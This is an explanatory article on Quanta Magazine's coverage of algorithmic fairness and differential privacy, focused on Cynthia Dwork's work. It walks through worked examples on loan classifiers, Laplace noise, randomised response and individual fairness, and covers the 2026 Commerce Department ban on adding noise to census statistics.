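# Quanta Magazine's coverage of algorithmic fairness and Cynthia Dwork's work

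## What Quanta has published on fairness and privacy

The Simons Foundation, a New York charity that supports research in mathematics and the basic sciences, launched the online science magazine Quanta Magazine in 2012. The magazine has covered privacy and algorithmic fairness only a handful of times. Computer scientists have tried to express both problems mathematically. The privacy problem is how to publish statistics about a population without exposing anyone in it. The fairness problem is how to tell whether an automated decision, such as one about a loan or a job, discriminates against some of the people it affects. Cynthia Dwork, a Harvard computer scientist who did founding work on both problems, is central to the three Quanta pieces that go furthest into the science, published in 2012, 2016 and 2024.

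### The magazine and its readers

Quanta's reporters cover mathematics, theoretical physics, theoretical computer science and the basic life sciences. *About Quanta* presents this as a complement to traditional news organisations, which already report well on health, technology and engineering. Algorithmic fairness fits both kinds of coverage because it is a branch of theoretical computer science, with definitions and proofs, and also a dispute about what lenders, courts and employers do to people. Quanta's three main pieces focus more on the definitions.

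Quanta is written for the general public. It is free and carries no advertising, and around 5 million readers visited the site in the year to July 2018, according to the Simons Foundation's *Quanta Magazine Celebrates Five Years of Public Service Science Journalism* (2018). The foundation explained in *Back Story* (2017) that it funds the magazine because mainstream outlets lack the money and the specialist writers to cover these subjects in depth. Other magazines reprint Quanta's articles. Wired republished the 2016 interview with Dwork, and Scientific American republished the 2012 privacy article, crediting it to "Simons Science News", Quanta's name at the time.

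The Simons Foundation also funds research on algorithmic fairness and has written about the field on its own site (Simons Foundation, 2021). The magazine's independence therefore matters more here than it would for a topic the foundation doesn't fund. Under Quanta's stated rules, its staff choose what to cover, nobody outside the newsroom reviews an article before publication, and researchers with foundation grants get no preference.

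### The pieces in order

- 10 December 2012: Erica Klarreich, in *Privacy by the Numbers*, explains differential privacy, a guarantee that the output of a data analysis is almost equally likely whether or not any one person's data are included.
- 23 November 2016: Kevin Hartnett interviews Dwork in *How to Force Our Machines to Play Fair* about her turn from privacy to fairness, and about how hard it is to decide which people an algorithm should treat alike.
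- 1 April 2021: Rachel Crowell interviews Rediet Abebe, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, in *A Computer Scientist Who Tackles Inequality Through Algorithms*.
- April 2021: the mathematician Steven Strogatz talks to Abebe at greater length on a Quanta podcast, *Rediet Abebe on Using Algorithms for Social Justice*.
- 10 March 2023: Sheon Han interviews Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University, who has worked on both privacy and fairness, in *The Researcher Who Would Teach Machines to Be Fair*.
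- 27 April 2023: Cynthia Rudin of Duke University argues for models that people can understand in *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI's Black Boxes*.
- 24 June 2024: Lakshmi Chandrasekaran, in *The Question of What's Fair Illuminates the Question of What's Hard*, reports that Dwork and two colleagues used a fairness tool, multicalibration, to strengthen a theorem about why some computational problems are hard.
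- 3 March 2025: Ben Brubaker, a staff writer, looks back over the subject in an email newsletter, *The Challenges of Making Fair Machines*.

Eight items in a little over twelve years is few for a magazine that was publishing three stories a week by the end of 2025 (Patel 2025, *A Year-End Message From Our Editor in Chief*). In May 2026, Quanta's tag page for *Differential privacy* listed two articles, Klarreich's and Hartnett's. The broader *Computer science* tag listed about 400 (45 pages of nine entries each), of which Klarreich's was the oldest.

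A looser definition of the subject would include a few more articles. Klarreich wrote in 2016 about how to cut a cake so that nobody envies anybody else's slice, and followed it with an explainer on why people disagree about what a fair division is, which Nautilus carries as *All Is Not Fair in Cake Cutting and Math*. *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, from October 2025, is about pricing software and fair prices. None of these concerns discrimination between groups of people. Nothing in Quanta's computer science listings for January to mid-April 2026, June to August or August to early November covers privacy or group fairness. The closest article is an October 2026 interview with Moritz Hardt, who wrote the first fairness paper with Dwork, but it is about the benchmarks that developers use to test AI models.

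### Cynthia Dwork

Dwork was well known in cryptography and distributed computing before she took up privacy. The biography on her Harvard page, *Cynthia Dwork A Brief Intellectual Biography*, lists an early encryption scheme of a type that could withstand quantum computers, and a method of fighting email spam that makes the sender's computer do some computation before sending a message. Cryptocurrencies later used the anti-spam idea under the name "proof of work".

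According to Klarreich, Dwork introduced differential privacy in 2005 with Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith. She began working on fairness in 2011 because, as she told Hartnett in the 2016 interview, she wanted something else to think about, had enjoyed the "social mission" of the privacy work, and could see that algorithms would soon help decide which advertisements people see, who gets into college and who gets a loan. She admitted that she had not foreseen how widely employers would use algorithms to screen job candidates. Her first paper on fairness, *Fairness Through Awareness*, appeared in 2012.

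When Hartnett spoke to Dwork, she was still at Microsoft Research and was due to join the Harvard faculty in January 2017. The Simons Foundation's *Cynthia Dwork* lists her as a Harvard professor and a distinguished scientist at Microsoft. Her recent honours include the US National Medal of Science in 2024 and the Japan Prize in 2026 (Boston Global Forum, 2026). On 4 June 2026 the US Secretary of Commerce issued a directive that forbids the Census Bureau from adding random noise to protect its statistics, which rules out differential privacy. Dwork (2026) urged scientists to speak out against the directive in *An American privacy emergency*, a post that other leaders in the field co-signed.

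### One loan decision and its vocabulary

Four of the eight pieces mention decisions about loans, and a single invented bank is enough to introduce the terms that researchers use.

Suppose the bank wants to lend to people who will repay. A program processes each application and returns a *score*, here the estimated probability that the applicant would repay in full. The bank picks a cut-off, say 50%, and lends to everyone who scores above it. The score and cut-off together make a *classifier*, a procedure that sorts people into categories such as "grant the loan" and "refuse it". A *protected group* is one that the law shields from discrimination, such as people of a particular race or sex.

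Now suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, A and B, and the program gives only two scores, 80% and 20%. In group A, 50 people score 80%, and 40 of them would repay. The other 50 score 20%, and 10 of them would repay. In group B, 25 people score 80%, and 20 of them would repay. The other 75 score 20%, and 15 of them would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
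| Would repay | 50 | 35 |
| Would default | 50 | 65 |
| Get a loan | 50 | 25 |
| Get a loan but would default | 10 | 5 |
| Get no loan but would repay | 10 | 15 |
| Base rate | 50% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50, or 20% | 5 of 65, or about 8% |
| False negative rate | 10 of 50, or 20% | 15 of 35, or about 43% |

The *base rate* is the share of a group that has the outcome in question, here repayment. A *false positive* is someone the classifier wrongly expects to repay, and a *false negative* is someone it wrongly expects to default. Both error rates are easy to misread because of their denominators. The *false positive rate* is the share of would-be defaulters who get a loan, not the share of loans that go bad. In group B, 5 of the 25 loans go bad, which is 20%, but the false positive rate is 5 out of 65 because the group has 65 would-be defaulters. The *false negative rate* is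 the share of reliable applicants whom the bank turns away.

Applicants have the most reason to care about that last figure. A reliable borrower in group B is more than twice as likely to be refused as a reliable borrower in group A, although the bank used the same program and cut-off for both. In criminal justice, by contrast, a "positive" is usually a prediction that someone will reoffend, so the false positive is the error that hurts the person. A real bank would have trouble filling in the table because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

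A *formal fairness criterion* is a condition precise enough that someone could check whether a classifier meets it. For example, this classifier fails the criterion "The false negative rate must be the same in both groups." Omer Reingold, a computer scientist whom the Simons Foundation interviewed in 2021, considers criteria that compare error rates between groups the most common kind. He also considers them the weakest, because a classifier can look fair on average and still discriminate among people within each group.

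### The interviews with other researchers

Abebe studies a different kind of decision, in which a government has a fixed amount of help to give out. In the written interview, she describes two cases. The first is financial aid for people at risk from "income shocks" such as a lost job or a medical bill. She found that a single upfront payment may need to go to completely different people than a monthly supplement would. The second is the assignment of Ethiopian school-leavers to the country's 40-odd public universities, a system she was helping the education ministry rethink. She suggests that everyone should get one of their top three choices, but that no university should end up with students from only one region or of only one gender. Neither she nor Crowell turns this fairness requirement into a formal criterion.

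The podcast gets closer. Abebe describes each household by its income, its savings, how often shocks hit it and how large they tend to be. (In the transcript, shocks follow a "pause-on-arrival process", surely a mishearing of "Poisson arrival", the standard model for events that occur at random with a fixed average frequency.) A household is "ruined" when its reserves fall below some threshold, so that it cannot pay the rent, for example. The planner divides a fixed budget to minimise the expected number of ruined households. Allocating by income alone, as many US programmes do, can send the money to quite different people, because a family just above the income line may be far more fragile than one below it.

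Strogatz points out that a planner could also choose to help whoever is in the most precarious position. A small example, not from the podcast, shows how this can conflict with minimising the expected number of ruined households. If there is money for only one of two households, and aid would cut the first's chance of ruin from 90% to 80% and the second's from 50% to 10%, helping the second prevents more ruin on average (0.4 of a household against 0.1), but the first is worse off. Abebe calls the choice between these aims "a very political decision", and complains that it often falls to some technician whom nobody has heard of. The podcast explains well how a vague goal becomes a mathematical one. But minimising the total number of ruined households doesn't limit how unevenly ruin is spread between, for example, Black and white families.

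Narayanan is the only interviewee besides Dwork whose work joins fairness and privacy. He made his name by showing that a few data points were enough to identify a person in the supposedly anonymous film ratings that Netflix released for a 2006 competition. He says this result "spurred the science of differential privacy". It may well have brought the idea a wider audience, but Klarreich dates the idea to 2005, before the competition began. On fairness, he recalls a talk titled "21 Fairness Definitions and Their Politics". Han mentions in the introduction that no single definition can satisfy all of them, but the interview doesn't explain any of the definitions in detail. Narayanan is more pointed about accuracy, saying that programs that predict who will be arrested do only slightly better than chance and that more data has not helped.

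Rudin objects to the secrecy and complexity of many models that inform decisions on bail, loans and biopsies. These models are "black boxes", either because a company owns them or because nobody can follow what they do. A common remedy is to add a second program that explains the first one's decisions. Rudin thinks this cannot work, because if the explanations were always right, the second program could replace the black box. Some explanations must therefore be wrong, and a person who was refused a loan cannot tell which. She would rather build a model that people can read from the start, and reports that her team has done so for mammograms without losing accuracy. Being able to read a model helps in finding discrimination, but it does not settle what counts as discrimination, and Rudin offers no criterion for that. The bank's one-line rule above, for example, is easy to read and still turns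 away 43% of the reliable borrowers in group B.

### The 2025 newsletter

Brubaker's edition of Fundamentals, Quanta's weekly email newsletter, is the only place where the magazine has treated these pieces as one body of work. The full text is available in a reader's repost on a personal blog, but Quanta does not appear to keep a copy on its own site.

Brubaker links Klarreich's article, Hartnett's interview and Chandrasekaran's report into a story that runs from privacy to fairness and back to pure theory, with the cake-cutting articles as a digression. He leaves out Abebe, Narayanan and Rudin. The selection makes sense for a newsletter about what theoretical computer science can contribute, but it makes the subject look more like one person's career than it is. He also wrongly credits differential privacy to Dwork "and two colleagues", where Klarreich names three.

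He writes that the mathematics can show what follows from choosing a definition of fairness, but not which definition to prefer. His links to other sites at the end include a post by the machine learning researcher Ben Recht, who thinks the whole mathematical approach to fairness is misguided.

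## The 2012 article on differential privacy

Klarreich opens her article in Quanta Magazine with a story showing that removing names is not enough to protect privacy. In 1997 Massachusetts began giving medical researchers the health records of state employees, with names, addresses and Social Security numbers removed. The governor, William Weld, assured the public that nobody could identify the patients. Within days a graduate student, Latanya Sweeney, found Weld's own records by matching the dates of birth, sexes and ZIP codes left in the data against the voter rolls, and sent them to him.

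Publishing only totals is not enough to protect privacy either. Klarreich imagines a snoop who knows that she belongs to a health database and asks two questions: how many people in it have diabetes, and how many people not named Erica Klarreich have diabetes? If the answers are 4,213 and 4,212, she has diabetes. A curator could refuse to answer such pairs, but spotting every harmful combination of questions is "NP-hard", which means there is probably no efficient way to do it. Outside information increases the risk. In 2008 Nils Homer and colleagues showed that someone who has a person's genome can often tell from published averages whether that person took part in a genetic study of a disease. The US National Institutes of Health then reversed a policy requiring researchers to post such averages.

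### The definition

Dwork and her colleagues stopped trying to anticipate attacks and asked what a privacy guarantee should promise. Their answer compares two databases, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them includes a particular person. Let M be a program that answers questions about a database with the help of random numbers, so that the same question can get different answers. M is differentially private, with privacy parameter ε, if for every such pair of databases and every set S of possible outputs

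Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S],

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. Klarreich calls the limit on the ratio R, so R = e^ε. When ε is 0.01, R is about 1.01, and no output is more than about 1% likelier with the person's data than without.

Suppose an attacker knows everyone else's data and thinks there is a 50% chance that Klarreich is in the database. After seeing an output with ε = 0.01, the attacker can raise that estimate to 50.25% at most. With ε = 1, the limit is 73%. Extra computing power or a better voter list doesn't change these limits.

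Early in the article, Klarreich explains that the guarantee covers only what a person's own data reveal, which prevents a common misunderstanding. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, anyone can infer that a known smoker is at higher risk, whether or not that smoker took part.

### Noise for one count

Suppose the true answer to a "How many people in the database...?" question is 157. The program adds or subtracts a random number and may return 153, 159 or even 292. Everyone may know how the program picks its random numbers, but nobody outside knows which number it picked.

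Klarreich gives the example of asking "How many people named Erica Klarreich are in the database?" and getting the answer 100. The name is so rare that the true count is almost certainly 0 or 1, so the noise added was either 100 or 99. If those two values are almost equally likely, the answer reveals almost nothing about her. Every other pair of neighbouring noise values must also be almost equally likely. The Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and tails off evenly on both sides, has this property. Its density at x is (ε/2)e^(−ε|x|), so changing x by 1, the most that one person can change a count, changes the density by a factor of at most e^ε.

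The average size of this noise is 1/ε, or 100 when ε = 0.01. That much noise makes a count of 157 useless, because about a quarter of the time the count will be off by more than 135 in one direction or the other. In a count of three million, an error of 100 hardly matters. Prying questions usually concern small numbers and research questions large ones, so the same noise can hide the answer to a prying question while barely affecting research results.

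In one technical slip, Klarreich calls R the "width" of the distribution, but the width is 1/ε. As the distribution gets wider, R falls towards 1. When ε is 0.01, for example, the width is 100 and R is 1.01. The numbers in the article are unaffected because she correctly gives the expected noise as the reciprocal of ε.

### Why privacy losses add up

A snoop could ask the same question repeatedly and average the answers. With ε = 0.01, the average of a million answers would typically be within 0.2 of the true count, close enough to detect one person. Any workable scheme therefore has to track the total privacy loss.

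The rule for combining privacy losses follows from the definition of differential privacy. If a program answers two questions with independent noise, the probability of a particular pair of answers is the product of two probabilities. One person's data can change the first by a factor of at most e^ε₁ and the second by at most e^ε₂, so they can change the product by at most e^(ε₁+ε₂). The losses add, even if the questioner chooses the second question after seeing the first answer. Researchers call this *composition*. It lets a curator set a total "privacy budget" and stop answering when the budget runs out. Frank McSherry, one of Dwork's co-authors, compares privacy to a nonrenewable resource that people could price as they price hours of work.

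The budget soon runs short when there are many questions. Klarreich gives the example of counting how many babies have each of 10,000 names, with a total ε of 0.01. If the curator treats each name as a separate question, each gets an ε of 0.000001 and noise of about 1,000,000, far more than any name's true count. But each baby has only one name, so removing a baby changes only one count, and only by one. The curator can therefore use the full ε of 0.01 for every count, which reduces the noise on each to about 100. Adam Smith, another co-author, noticed this in 2005, and Dwork told Klarreich that "something inside me went, 'Wow!'"

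*Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, which the four published the next year (Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith, 2006), gives the general principle in its title. *Sensitivity* is the most that one person's data can change the answers, summed over all of them, and the noise added to each answer should have an average size equal to the sensitivity divided by ε. Klarreich explains the idea without using the word "sensitivity". The 2006 definition compares databases in which one person's record has been replaced rather than removed, and renaming a baby from Emma to Olivia changes two counts. On that definition, the noise in her baby-name example would be about 200, twice her figure. Neither figure is wrong, but a value of ε means little unless the reader knows which comparison it refers to. The paper called its guarantee "ε-indistinguishability"; the name "differential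 privacy" came slightly later.

### Randomised response

Noise can also be added before anyone collects the data. In a video in Quanta Magazine's 2016 interview, Dwork explains how to survey people about embarrassing or even illicit habits. The method, *randomised response*, dates from the 1960s. In the standard version, each respondent secretly flips a coin. If it lands tails, they answer truthfully. If it lands heads, they flip again and say "yes" for heads or "no" for tails, whatever the truth.

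Someone who has the habit says "yes" with probability 3/4 (1/2 from truthful answers and 1/4 from the second coin). Someone who doesn't have it says "yes" with probability 1/4, so a "yes" doesn't prove that a person has the habit. Each answer is three times as likely from one group as from the other, so the method is differentially private with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

The surveyor can still estimate how common the habit is. If a share p of people have it, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2, so if 350 out of 1,000 people say "yes", the best estimate of p is 20%. The coins alone typically throw the estimate off by about 27 people in 1,000, while a curator who held the true answers and added Laplace noise with the same ε would be off by about one. The advantage of the coins is that respondents don't have to trust anyone with their true answers.

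The introduction to the same interview overstates the guarantee. It says a person can contribute genetic data to a medical database without fear that anyone will work out which data are hers, or whether she took part. This omits the word "almost", which the method requires. If the output were exactly as likely with any one person's data as without it, removing people one at a time would never change the probabilities, so a full database would produce the same answers as an empty one. Klarreich's article says that no useful algorithm meets the exact standard, although it also quotes Dwork saying that people who allow the use of their data "incur no additional risk".

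### From OnTheMap to the 2020 Census

In 2012 Klarreich named only one real-world use of differential privacy, the US Census Bureau's OnTheMap project, and said little about it except that it gave researchers access to agency data. OnTheMap shows commuting patterns and has used differential privacy since 2008, according to the post by Dwork and colleagues.

The Census Bureau later adopted differential privacy for the 2020 Census. From 1990 to 2010 it had relied mainly on *swapping*, which exchanges details between records at random. In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines recounts that the bureau then found it fairly easy to reconstruct individual records from its published tables. He writes that differential privacy kept the statistics more useful than the other methods that stopped this attack. *A Trump push to cut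 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), an NPR story published by Michigan Public, reports that officials also pointed to faster computers and wider access to voter lists and commercial data. The risk was that someone could use Sweeney's method on a national scale.

The bureau added noise to the detailed figures that states use to draw voting districts, but not to the state totals that determine seats in Congress. Early tests alarmed many users of the data, and Republican officials in Alabama sued. They eventually dropped the case, and states across the country drew their maps from the noisy figures.

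Some critics think there was too little danger to justify the change. The researcher Steven Ruggles described the case against swapping as "laughably exaggerated" in The Center Square's *Census Bureau plans 2030 count as 2020 lawsuit continues* (2026). America First Legal, a conservative group that has sued over the 2020 Census, complained instead that the noise favoured urban, Democratic-leaning areas over rural ones. However, the same story cites an analysis by the National Conference of State Legislatures showing that the noise tended to increase rural counts. Desfontaines accepts that the 2020 figures were less accurate than those of 2010. He adds that demographers had been working with noisy data for decades, and that the new method only made the noise impossible to ignore.

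### The 2026 order

The Department of Commerce's directive of 4 June 2026, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (DAO 216-26), covers everything that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. It requires the bureaus to prefer "coarsening", such as rounding figures or grouping ages into ranges. They may withhold figures only as a last resort and must not add noise. The legal duty of confidentiality still applies.

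The order contains very little argument. It makes "accurate and objective information" a primary objective and declares noise inconsistent with the department's policies. Kristen Eichamer, a department spokesperson, told NPR that "indiscriminate" noise had undermined confidence in the statistics, but did not respond when NPR asked for examples.

In August, the Census Bureau defended the ban more fully in *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*. The bureau wrote that noise was meant to protect people but had led to concerns that the statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy. It also conceded that coarsening and withholding data can reduce the detail available, especially for small places and groups. The bureau counts swapping and synthetic data as noise too, so the ban extends well beyond differential privacy. The ban does not affect data already published, and outside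 researchers who work with confidential census records may still use noise in their own reports.

Dwork and colleagues object that the order returns the bureaus to techniques from the early 1970s and that it was motivated by politics, not science. They point to the Center for Renewing America, a group founded by the White House budget director, Russell Vought. In an explainer, the group complains that differential privacy would make it impossible to learn individuals' citizenship status, even if the census asked about it. Federal law forbids the bureau from publishing anything that identifies an individual's answers, so Dwork and colleagues regard this as a complaint about the law working as intended. They also accuse the department of bypassing legally required procedures, a charge that is harder to judge. The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026) notes that internal orders of this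 kind do not normally need public notice and comment, though many statisticians at a session on the policy thought the process was inadequate for such a large change.

Their technical objection is that coarsening data can destroy detail without protecting anyone. They imagine a county with two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The bureau cannot legally publish a single firm's number of employees, so it publishes only totals for two firms. Suppose the two firms in North Bend have 14 employees between them, the two bottling companies have 10, and the county's two publicly owned firms, the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottling company, have 16. Adding the first and last totals counts the North Bend brewery twice and each bottling company once. Subtracting the 10 bottling employees leaves 20, so the brewery has 10 employees. This is the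 same method as in the diabetes example, and it works because every total is exact.

The bureau could withhold one of the totals, but somebody might then work out the missing figure from other tables, so it would have to withhold some of those as well. The North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026) warns of "cascading data gaps". John Abowd, who led the 2020 changes as the bureau's chief scientist, expects that most mapmakers would find the coarsened data unusable for the next redistricting.

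Alessandro Acquisti of MIT and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University checked whether 303 findings from 93 published studies held up under differential privacy, which adds noise to protect people's data. According to MIT Sloan's *New research finds privacy protections preserve most social science findings*, a press release of October 2026, about 91% of the conclusions held up under commonly used settings and 77% under much stronger ones. That is good evidence against the claim that noise makes data worthless for research, though roughly one conclusion in eleven changed at ordinary settings. Because a typical finding draws on many people's data, the result is weaker evidence of how noise affects the population count of a single village.

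The order's first visible effect was to delay the one-year results of the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual survey of households. On 4 August the Bureau (2026) set a date for its income and poverty statistics but none for these results. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, complained to the Commerce Secretary about an "indefinite delay". The results came out on 29 October for places with at least 65,000 people, with a shorter version for places with at least 20,000. The five-year results, which cover much smaller places, will be a harder test. On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working towards releasing them in January 2027.

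The survey has until 2029 to comply in full. For the 2030 Census, the bureau plans to publish trial data in mid-2027 and ask for comments. A new administration could revoke the order before the count, but much of the preparation will be done by then. OnTheMap may outlast the other uses for a while because it draws on state unemployment insurance records, and the bureau will keep adding noise to such products wherever its existing agreements with the states require it.

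### Models pretrained on public data

Developers also use differential privacy to train machine learning models. They limit how much any one training example can change the model, then add noise to each update. The noise makes the model less accurate, so developers often pretrain it on public web data and use differential privacy only when training it further on sensitive data, which means the privacy guarantee covers only the sensitive data.

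Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini criticise this shortcut in *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* (2022), which Brubaker's newsletter links to. People do not necessarily mean to share publicly available data for every purpose. Someone may post their phone number for one group of readers, or somebody else may post it, and a model can memorise and repeat it. Tramèr and colleagues fear that calling such a model "private" will erode trust in the term. They also doubt that the shortcut works as well as it seems to. Researchers often test it on "private" images that closely resemble the public ones, so the results are weak evidence of how well it would work on medical scans. The largest models run only on powerful servers, so using one may mean sending sensitive data to another company.

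In *Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?* (2023), Arun Ganesh and colleagues argue that training must first find a promising region among the possible models and then refine the model within it, and that noise does most harm in the first stage. Their argument explains why developers want public data but does not answer the objection about consent. Google took a more direct approach in 2025 by training VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, with differential privacy from the start. By Google's account, it performs about as well as models trained without differential privacy five years earlier. Its privacy guarantee covers each passage of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) rather than each person, so the model can still learn a phone number that appears in many passages.

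## The 2016 interview on treating individuals and groups fairly

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) proposed *individual fairness*, the requirement that people who are similar for the task at hand receive similar treatment. In a 2016 interview with Kevin Hartnett for Quanta Magazine, Dwork explained why she wanted such a requirement but gave none of the mathematics that makes it precise.

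### Students steered to mathematics or finance

Dwork asks Hartnett to imagine a minority group that steers its cleverest students towards mathematics and science, and a majority that steers its cleverest towards finance. Someone who wants a quick program for finding clever students might have it look for people who study finance. Because the majority is much larger, the program will usually be right.

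Suppose there are 900 majority students and 100 minority students, half of each group is talented, and the steering is perfect. A program that picks the finance students classifies all 900 majority students correctly and all 100 minority students wrongly. It is 90% accurate, but it rejects every talented minority student and accepts every minority student who isn't talented. A program that also uses each student's group can pick the minority's mathematicians instead and classify everyone correctly. Ignoring group membership therefore reduces accuracy as well as fairness.

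The bad program also accepts exactly half of each group. In the paper, Dwork and colleagues use this example to argue that equal acceptance rates, which they call "statistical parity", do not make a classifier fair. The interview leaves this out. Another of their examples is a firm that deliberately interviews weak minority candidates to build a case against hiring the group. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky had told them of a milder version, in which auditors check that a firm interviews enough minority candidates but nobody checks that it invites the best ones.

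Dwork tells Hartnett that the "awareness" in the title means "cross-cultural awareness". In the paper, it means knowing how similar any two people are. The two explanations are compatible, since anyone who understood both cultures would count a minority mathematician as similar to a majority financier. The paper contrasts awareness with "fairness through blindness", which means deleting sensitive facts such as race or sex from the data. Blindness often fails because other data reveal those facts. In one study the paper cites, researchers could use the stated preferences of a man's male Facebook friends to predict whether he was interested in men.

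### A limit on how differently people fare

The paper's classifier gives each person a set of probabilities, one for each possible outcome. A *similarity metric* gives the distance d(x, y) between any two people x and y for a given task. If M(x) stands for x's probabilities, the classifier is individually fair when every pair of people satisfies

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For a loan, which an applicant either gets or doesn't, D can simply be the difference between the two applicants' chances. If the distance between them is 0.1 and one has a 70% chance, the other's chance must lie between 60% and 80%. At distance 0 their chances must be equal, and at distance 1 the condition allows any difference at all.

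The condition applies to applicants' chances, not their results, so two identical applicants may each have a 70% chance of getting a loan, and one may get it while the other doesn't. Many people would find that hard to accept.

Giving everybody the same chance of a loan always satisfies the condition, so the lender also needs a way to choose among fair classifiers. Suppose it expects to gain £100 by lending to Ann and to lose £50 by lending to Bob, and the distance between them is 0.1. Without the condition, the lender would accept Ann and refuse Bob. Under the condition, its best choice is to accept Ann for certain and give Bob a 90% chance, which lowers its expected profit from £100 to £55. If it expected to lose £150 on Bob, it would do best to refuse him and give Ann only a 10% chance, so fairness in this sense can make people worse off without helping anyone.

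Finding the best fair classifier for a large population is the same problem with more people. The expected loss is a sum of probabilities multiplied by fixed amounts, and each constraint compares the probabilities of two people. Linear programming, a standard method for problems of this form, would solve it efficiently even for a bank with 200 applicants, which would have 19,900 pairs to compare.

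Dwork and colleagues designed their scheme so that fairness would not depend on the lender's good intentions. Their main example is an advertising network that sorted visitors to a website into 66 market segments, which Capital One used to decide which credit card to show them. Under the scheme, the network would assign the segments subject to the fairness condition. Capital One could say which assignments it preferred, and any decision it then based on the segment alone would still satisfy the condition.

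Differential privacy has the same property, since nobody can make a private answer less private by analysing it further. It is a special case of the fairness condition in which databases take the place of people, published answers take the place of outcomes, and the distance between two databases is ε times the number of people who are in only one of them. D must then compare probabilities by their ratio, which gives a stricter condition. If one person has a 70% chance of acceptance, someone at distance 0.1 must have a chance between about 67% and 73%, because the limit on the ratio also applies to the chance of refusal. Dwork doesn't mention in the interview that the mathematics carried over.

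### When acceptance rates come out equal

Hartnett asks when fairness to individuals would not produce fairness to groups. Dwork gives the example of a college that admits everyone above a certain test score. If one group scores much lower than the other, the college will admit fewer people from that group.

That is true, but the threshold isn't fair to individuals either. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and each point counts as a distance of 0.01. With a cutoff of 70, an applicant who scores 69 has no chance and one who scores 70 is certain of a place, although the condition allows their chances to differ by only one percentage point. Any hard cutoff breaks the condition unless the metric has a large gap at the cutoff.

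The example works if the college instead holds a lottery in which each applicant's percentage chance of admission equals their score. Applicants with similar scores then have similar chances, so the lottery satisfies individual fairness. But if one group's scores are all shifted 20 points lower than another's, its acceptance rate will be 20 percentage points lower.

Dwork and colleagues worked out how large such a gap can be. Take two groups of equal size and pair each member of one with a member of the other, keeping the average distance within pairs as small as possible. That average is called the *earthmover distance*. Under individual fairness, two people's chances of acceptance can't differ by more than the distance between them, so the groups' acceptance rates can't differ by more than the average distance, which is 0.2 in the college example. As long as no two people are more than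 1 apart, some individually fair classifier always has a gap that large. Individual fairness therefore guarantees nearly equal acceptance rates only when the two groups are nearly alike under the metric.

When the groups are far apart, a hostile company can exploit the difference. In an example adapted from the paper, 100 people in a population of 1,000 belong to a minority. A metric based on credit scores puts 90 of them in a low-scoring cluster, together with 90 of the 900 majority members, far from everybody else. The company can then show everyone in that cluster an advertisement unpleasant enough to drive them away. It loses 90% of the minority and 10% of the majority, even though it treats similar people alike.

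### Fair affirmative action

Adding a requirement of equal acceptance rates can rule out almost every useful classifier. If the whole minority is in the low-scoring cluster, the lender has to treat nearly everyone the same. Dwork and colleagues therefore relax the condition that similar people be treated similarly when comparing people across groups, but keep it within each group. Their method, "fair affirmative action", matches each minority member with a set of counterparts in the majority, using every majority member equally often and keeping the total distance as small as possible. It then finds a fair classifier for the majority that takes into account the lender's losses on the minority, and gives each minority member the average of their counterparts' chances of acceptance. The two groups' acceptance rates are then equal, or as nearly equal as the designer specifies.

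In the interview, Dwork says that for test scores this would "boil down, in some sense" to a rule in Texas and several other states. The rule guarantees the top students from each high school a place at any state university, including the flagship in Austin. It shares the idea of comparing people with their own group first, but is only loosely similar to the paper's method. Texas ranks students within schools, so the rule favours racial balance only because the schools are segregated. In evenly mixed schools, it could leave the gap between the groups as wide as before. The paper's method uses group membership directly and aims at equal rates regardless of the schools' racial mix. The Texas rule also sets a hard cutoff within each school, which the paper's condition rules out.

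Dwork also draws a comparison with a proposal by John Roemer, a Yale expert on distributive justice. Under his proposal, a college would sort applicants by their mothers' level of education, rank them within each level by the hours they spend on homework, and take the top students from each. Roemer argues against ranking everyone together because a student who has never seen anybody study for long hours may not realise it is possible. Dwork recognised this from her own childhood. She practised the piano for half an hour a day until she heard another student at her high school play a Beethoven sonata, then began practising about four hours a day.

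The paper lists two of Roemer's books as related work but doesn't use this proposal. The closest idea in the paper, mentioned briefly, is to change the metric so that the strongest members of the minority count as similar to the strongest members of the majority. The justification is that the original metric may miss potential that people lacked the resources to develop. On this view, the conflict between individual and group fairness is largely about which differences should count. Binns (2019) likewise argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that the two are not fundamentally in conflict.

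A designer who uses group membership may face a legal challenge. Some scholars assume that taking race into account to prevent bias against Black people discriminates against white people, and try to justify the practice as affirmative action. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, an article in the California Law Review, questions that assumption.

### Who is similar to whom

All of this depends on having a metric, and Dwork tells Hartnett that finding one makes fairness "a much harder problem" than privacy. An admissions officer may have to compare two students who have little in common but would be equally welcome. The right metric also depends on the task, since advertisers may reasonably treat people differently when selling hair products but not when selling financial products. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) gives the medical example of a young, obese person and an old, fit person, who look very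 different on paper but may have a similar risk of stroke.

Dwork was more hopeful in 2011. The paper suggests that a regulator could impose a metric or a civil rights organisation could propose one, and notes that lenders and colleges already use rough metrics such as credit scores and combinations of grades and test results. It also suggests that machine learning could help build a metric, especially for comparing people within the same group. In the interview, Dwork says she has "no idea" how to get a good answer from machine learning and doubts that people can agree on who is similar to whom. She still recommends "sunshine", by which she means that whoever uses a metric should publish it, and that people should have the right to dispute it and influence how it changes.

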